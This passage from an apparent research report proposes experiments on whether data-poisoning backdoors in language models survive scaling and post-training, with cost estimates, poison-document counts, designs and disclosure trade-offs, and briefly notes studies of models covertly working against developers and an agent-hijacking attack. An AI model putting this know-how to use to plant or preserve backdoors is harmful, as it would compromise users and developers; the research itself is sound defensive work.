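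Twenty runs at the bottom and two at the top may look lopsided, but it is close to the best use of the money. Suppose the aim is to measure the difference between two sizes. With n₁ and n₂ runs, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ between seeds, and costs c₁ and c₂ per run, the uncertainty is

variance = σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂

For a fixed budget, this is smallest when

n₁/n₂ = (σ₁/σ₂) · √(c₂/c₁)

A tenfold larger Chinchilla-optimal model also needs ten times the data, so each run takes 100 times the compute. If results vary equally across seeds at both sizes, the smaller model should get ten times as many runs, which still leaves the larger model with ten times as much compute in total. The largest model needs at least two runs, because a single run can't show how much results vary across seeds. The middle sizes need few runs, since they mainly show whether the trend bends. The variation across seeds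 may well differ between sizes, so a team should measure it in the small models before fixing the rest of the plan.

If the number of poisoned documents needed grows in proportion to the training data, it would rise from 250 to about 1,350 in the 70-billion-parameter runs, which would be easy to detect. Slower growth would be harder to rule out. If 100 documents still failed and 250 still worked, the steepest power law that fits the whole range would have an exponent of about 0.19, compared with 0.30 now, and the worst-case estimate for a 15-trillion-token corpus would fall from about 840 documents to about 400.

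All comparisons should use finished runs, since Halder and colleagues found that sensitivity to poison changes during training.

### One poisoned base model, four kinds of post-training

One experiment could address two published requests. Bowen and colleagues ask others to check their findings with full fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how midtraining affects poison. Researchers could post-train copies of one poisoned base model in four ways, crossing the training method (LoRA or full fine-tuning) with the sequence of stages (short or more complete). The poison, the trigger and the clean data for each stage would stay the same.

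Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter recipe would be a good starting point. The short version of the experiment could use their SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, which took about 100 GPU-hours. A longer version would add 10 billion tokens of midtraining and use 20 times as much reinforcement learning, for a total of about 1,000 GPU-hours. The longer version is still far from a commercial pipeline, but it includes the stage that earlier experiments left out.

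The researchers would first tune the learning rate for each of the four versions on an unpoisoned model, until all four do about equally well on ordinary commands. Hu and colleagues' clean model got the first word right in 64.6% of tasks, which could serve as the target. If LoRA can't reach that score at any learning rate, that is worth reporting, because the comparison couldn't separate the effects of forgetting from those of weaker training. Three poisoned base models, one clean one and three learning rates per version would take about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $40,000.

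The value of crossing the two factors is that it shows whether they interact. Write F for the attack success rate (ASR) after full fine-tuning, L for the rate after LoRA, and s and c for short and complete post-training. The interaction is

I = (F_c − F_s) − (L_c − L_s)

Suppose LoRA gives 50% after the short version and 45% after the complete one, while full fine-tuning gives 45% and 10%. Then I is −30 points. In this case, longer training removes much of the backdoor only if it updates all the weights, and neither a LoRA study nor a short full fine-tuning study would have found this.

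The clean data must be chosen carefully. Sanderson et al. and Hu et al. took their preference pairs from the same public collection of safety conversations, and both used the poisoned SFT model as the reference that DPO keeps the new model close to, but DPO suppressed only the jailbreak backdoor. The crossed design should therefore include one backdoor that the safety data contradicts and one that it doesn't address.

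It would only partly answer Bowen and colleagues' request, because they poison models during fine-tuning. To answer it fully, someone could repeat their runs with full fine-tuning. If their examples average 500 tokens, five passes through 5,000 of them would take only about 5 GPU-hours for a 72-billion-parameter model. The difficulty is memory, since the model and optimizer would fill at least 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Even with a tenfold overhead, all 350 or so combinations would take roughly 5,000 GPU-hours and cost about $10,000.

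### Changing one part of a model family at a time

Researchers could avoid the confounding in comparisons such as Llama with Qwen by training new models from scratch and changing one thing in each. No published proposal sets this out in detail, but the reversed trend in Gemma-2 is a good reason to try it.

The baseline could again be Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-string trigger. Three variants would train on the same data, each with one change to the model: a different dense architecture, a mixture-of-experts architecture, or a different tokenizer. Two more would change only the clean corpus, perhaps to a more heavily filtered one and to one with a large share of synthetic text. The poisoned documents, their number and the post-training would be the same in every run.

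The main score should be Pass@1. The baseline's Pass@32 is 92.7%, so a variant that is easier to poison could score at most 7.3 points higher. Pass@1 averaged 50.9% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, so detecting a 20-point difference would take six or seven runs per variant. Seven runs of each of the six models would need about 77,000 GPU-hours, or $154,000.

Using a 1.7-billion-parameter model would take about 27,000 GPU-hours per variant, twice as many as the larger model. Each run takes less than half as many GPU-hours, but the smaller model's single-answer success rate is too low to drop by 20 points. Pass@32 varies so much between seeds that each variant would need about 35 runs.

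A further variant could test Bowen and colleagues' suggestion about distillation. One small model would be trained on the poisoned text in the usual way, and another would be trained on the same text to match a larger model's predictions. If only the second were unusually easy to poison, distillation would be a much more convincing explanation for the Gemma-2 results.

### Harder behaviours with the same amount of poison

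Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues leave open how well poisoning works for more complex behaviours. Hu and colleagues' examples include triggers that require more than matching a string, and code flaws tailored to each codebase. To test this, researchers would need to plant behaviours of varying complexity, using the same numbers of poisoned documents for each and keeping the documents' length and style the same.

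Harmless behaviours are enough for this experiment. The series could start with gibberish and progress to answering in German, writing a fixed command that prints a code word, writing a command that prints the current folder's name, and writing a code comment that correctly describes the function below it. The model can't produce the last two by memorising a single string.

Researchers need to measure how difficult each behaviour is to learn independently of the poisoning results, or they will be tempted to call a behaviour difficult because it took more poison. One way is to train a clean model on each behaviour without a trigger and count the examples it needs. This also gives a maximum score for each behaviour, and researchers can then define the required poison count as the number of poisoned documents needed to reach half that score.

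Training a separate model for every combination would be wasteful. With five behaviours and five counts (250, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000), each model can carry all five behaviours, each with its own trigger and a different count. Rotating the counts means that five models cover all 25 combinations:

| Model | Gibberish | German | Fixed command | Adapted command | Code comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
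| 1 | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 250 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 64,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Repeating the set with three seeds takes 15 runs. At 4 billion parameters, they would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, or $55,000, compared with $275,000 for separate models. Checking for interference would again require some single-behaviour runs.

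Scoring also gets harder along the series. Hu and colleagues could search the output for the attacker's command. A judge model then rated the matches as commands that would work in 98.5% of cases for the ordinary string and 93.7% for the rare one. An adapted command has no fixed text to search for, so the researchers would have to run each answer in a sealed test environment and check the result.

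### Harmless markers in a real training run

The previous designs imitate a frontier training run, and only a developer can test a real one. The safest way, which this report proposes, is to plant harmless associations, such as a nonsense phrase that makes the model mention an invented flower.

The developer would create 120 such markers and randomly assign 20 to each of six document counts: 0, 50, 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. It would add the documents to the pretraining corpus after filtering, and separately run copies through its filters to see how many would have got in from the web. The rest of the run would go ahead as planned. After pretraining, midtraining, SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, the developer would run the same tests to see which markers still work.

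The markers would require very little extra computation. At 500 tokens per document, they would make up about 0.0014% of a 15-trillion-token corpus and take about 85 of the 6 million GPU-hours in a run as large as Apertus's. The main requirements are staff time and a company willing to put something unnecessary into an expensive model.

A frontier training run can't be repeated with several seeds, so the experiment should use many markers in one run. If 20 markers are each inserted the same number of times and half survive, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish frequent survival from rare survival. This margin doesn't account for differences between training runs, because all the markers are in the same run. Repeating the test in each new model would gradually provide evidence about those differences.

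The survival of an invented flower, like that of gibberish, would be weak evidence about whether a jailbreak backdoor would survive. Some markers should therefore go against what post-training teaches without being dangerous, such as giving a one-word answer to a request for a detailed explanation. If even the neutral markers disappeared at 16,000 documents, that would be quite strong evidence that simple attacks through the web don't work.

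### Predictions and decision rules

The thresholds in the following table are judgement calls, and results between them would not favour any interpretation. "Works" means that the backdoor meets the success criterion chosen in advance.

| Experiment and cost | Carries over and gets worse | May not carry over | Current designs cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size ladder, $3.6 million | 250 documents work at 70 billion parameters, and at most 400 are needed in the 7-billion model trained on the same data | The 70-billion model needs 600 or more | 250 work at 70 billion, but the 7-billion model needs 600 or more on the same data |
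| Crossed post-training, $40,000 | All four versions keep at least half of the highest Pass@1 | Both complete versions fall below a tenth of the short ones | With complete post-training, the backdoor survives LoRA but not full fine-tuning, or the reverse |
| One change at a time, $154,000 | Every variant stays within 20 points of the baseline | Only the variants most like production models fall below 5% | Even a new tokenizer or dense architecture shifts Pass@1 by about 40 points, as much as the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters |
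| Harder behaviours, $55,000 | The hardest behaviour needs less than 10 times as many documents as gibberish | It needs over 100 times as many, or fails at 64,000 | The required count doesn't follow the measured difficulty |
| Real training run, mostly staff time | Most markers planted with 250 documents survive every stage | Few survive even at 16,000 | Survival depends mainly on the kind of marker or on the developer |

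Researchers should register these rules before training starts, along with the main measure, the stage at which it counts and the grounds for excluding a run. Otherwise they have too many ways to find a pattern after seeing the results. Hu and colleagues' set-up has two measures, four stages and two triggers, so it allows 16 possible tests of a size trend. If the tests were independent and size had no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. The tests are related, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

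It would help even more if supporters of each reading put probabilities on the outcomes. If one side gives a result an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, seeing it should shift the odds toward the first side by a factor of four. If both give it 60%, the experiment can't help decide between them. People who hold the agnostic view should have to make predictions too, for example that changing the training recipe will matter more than a tenfold change in model size.

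The developer of a commercial model could publish a cryptographic hash of the marker list and the analysis plan. A hash is a short code that reveals nothing about a file but changes if anyone edits it. The triggers would stay secret during the test, and outsiders could later confirm that the company hadn't dropped any that gave inconvenient results.

The behaviour series and the crossed design should probably be run first. If nothing more useful to an attacker than gibberish survives post-training at a few thousand documents, it would be hard to justify spending $3.6 million to locate the gibberish threshold more precisely. If a more serious behaviour survives, the ladder should test that behaviour as well.

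### Open models as test beds

Openly documented models make some of these experiments much cheaper. *Olmo 3* describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6.1 trillion tokens for about $2.75 million, and classes it as fully open, unlike models whose developers release only the weights. Hu and colleagues based the structure of their own pipeline on that model's recipe, so results from the two would be fairly easy to compare.

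The model's developers did its midtraining as two parallel runs, each on 100 billion tokens and 512 GPUs, and merged the results. This took about a day and a half including evaluations, which is about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000. A team could spend about $18,000 to resume pretraining on 50 billion tokens that include poison, and then repeat the midtraining. The experiment would cost less than $100,000 in total and would show whether midtraining removes a backdoor from a model more than twice the size of any in the pretraining experiments so far.

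Poison added just before midtraining has had little time to fade, so the test would be biased towards finding that the backdoor survives. Merging two sets of weights might also weaken the backdoor, so the researchers should test the model before and after the merge.

*Olmo 3* also lists two larger fully open models, Apertus and K2-V2, each with 70 billion parameters. Repeating Apertus's training would cost about $12 million, but resuming it briefly would be affordable. For comparison, *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a 70-billion-parameter Llama model adapted for Southeast Asian languages. Its 200 billion tokens of further pretraining and some instruction tuning took about 76,000 GPU-hours, or $150,000 at the same price. As with Pythia, a closely matched resumed run would need the saved optimizer state.

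Apertus was trained with about a third of the computation estimated for GPT-4 and about one seventy-fifth of that estimated for Grok 4. Experiments on open models can therefore considerably reduce how far findings must be extrapolated to apply to frontier models, but some extrapolation would still be needed.

### Access to closed models

Government institutes already work with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and found two security flaws that, combined with an attack that hijacks the agent, let an intruder take control in about half of attempts. But CAISI was testing a product, and the marker experiment requires changing the training data. The joint study by the UK institute and Anthropic is a closer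 precedent, because company researchers pretrained poisoned models for it.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI opened a newer route to these experiments by pledging to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training. Anthropic's first evaluator is Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

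None of OpenAI's four announced assessments is about poisoning. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. The commentator thezvi welcomes the projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access, because they are brief pilots and OpenAI limits whom the evaluators can talk to.

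Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that independent experiments should ideally come with the same codebase and infrastructure access an employee would have. An evaluator with that access could probably run small poisoning experiments on the company's own training code. Planting markers in a production run would require more, because the evaluators would need to arrive before the company finalises its data and stay until after the last stage of training. By comparison, the outside team that investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face incident had six days on site.

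Evaluators could run a weaker version of this experiment without planting anything, using only read access to the training corpus and saved checkpoints. A corpus of trillions of tokens contains many odd phrases that always appear next to the same word or claim. Evaluators could pick phrases that occur about 50, 250 or 1,000 times and test whether the model still makes the connection after each stage of training. This version is weaker because the counts aren't randomly assigned, and phrases that occur more often may also come from better sources or more familiar subjects. Still, it seems the most realistic first test on a closed model.

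It may become possible to run the same test at more companies, which would show how much the poisoning's survival depends on the developer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

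### Cost, secrecy and safety

Cost is a serious obstacle only for the size ladder. The other three experiments that outsiders can run would cost about $250,000 in total, which a well-funded academic group could afford. At $3.6 million, the ladder is too expensive for most universities but not for the companies concerned. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, and the ladder would cost less than 0.4% of that.

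Secrecy is harder to overcome. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Both companies have since described looser terms. Anthropic says that evaluators it has already worked with can decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

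A marker study could still be useful with such redactions if the parties agreed on them beforehand. Readers need the number of documents per marker, the share that survived each stage, and the size of the model and corpus to within a factor of about three, but not the training recipe. Without even approximate sizes, the result could show that a backdoor survived but would add little to any estimate of a trend.

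The experiments could also leave a working backdoor behind. In the small-model experiments, researchers can use harmless commands, keep the models off the internet and not release the weights. In a commercial model, the markers would reach millions of users, so the triggers should be phrases that nobody types by accident. The associations can also have side effects, as Clarke and colleagues' experiment with outdated bird names showed. A developer should try the markers in a small model first and look for changes beyond the intended one.

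Publishing the results would help attackers somewhat. They would benefit most from learning how many poisoned documents survive a real pipeline, because they can't test this now without waiting for a new model and guessing what went into it. Researchers have made different choices about what to release. Souly and colleagues released no code or data that might help an attacker, while Hu and colleagues published their code.

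A company testing a production model should probably compromise by publishing survival rates by number of poisoned documents and stage, while sharing the documents and filter details only with other developers and government institutes. If a small number of documents worked, the company would have good reason to delay publication until it had a defence. It should set a maximum delay when it registers the experiment, because otherwise the most important results would be the easiest to withhold.
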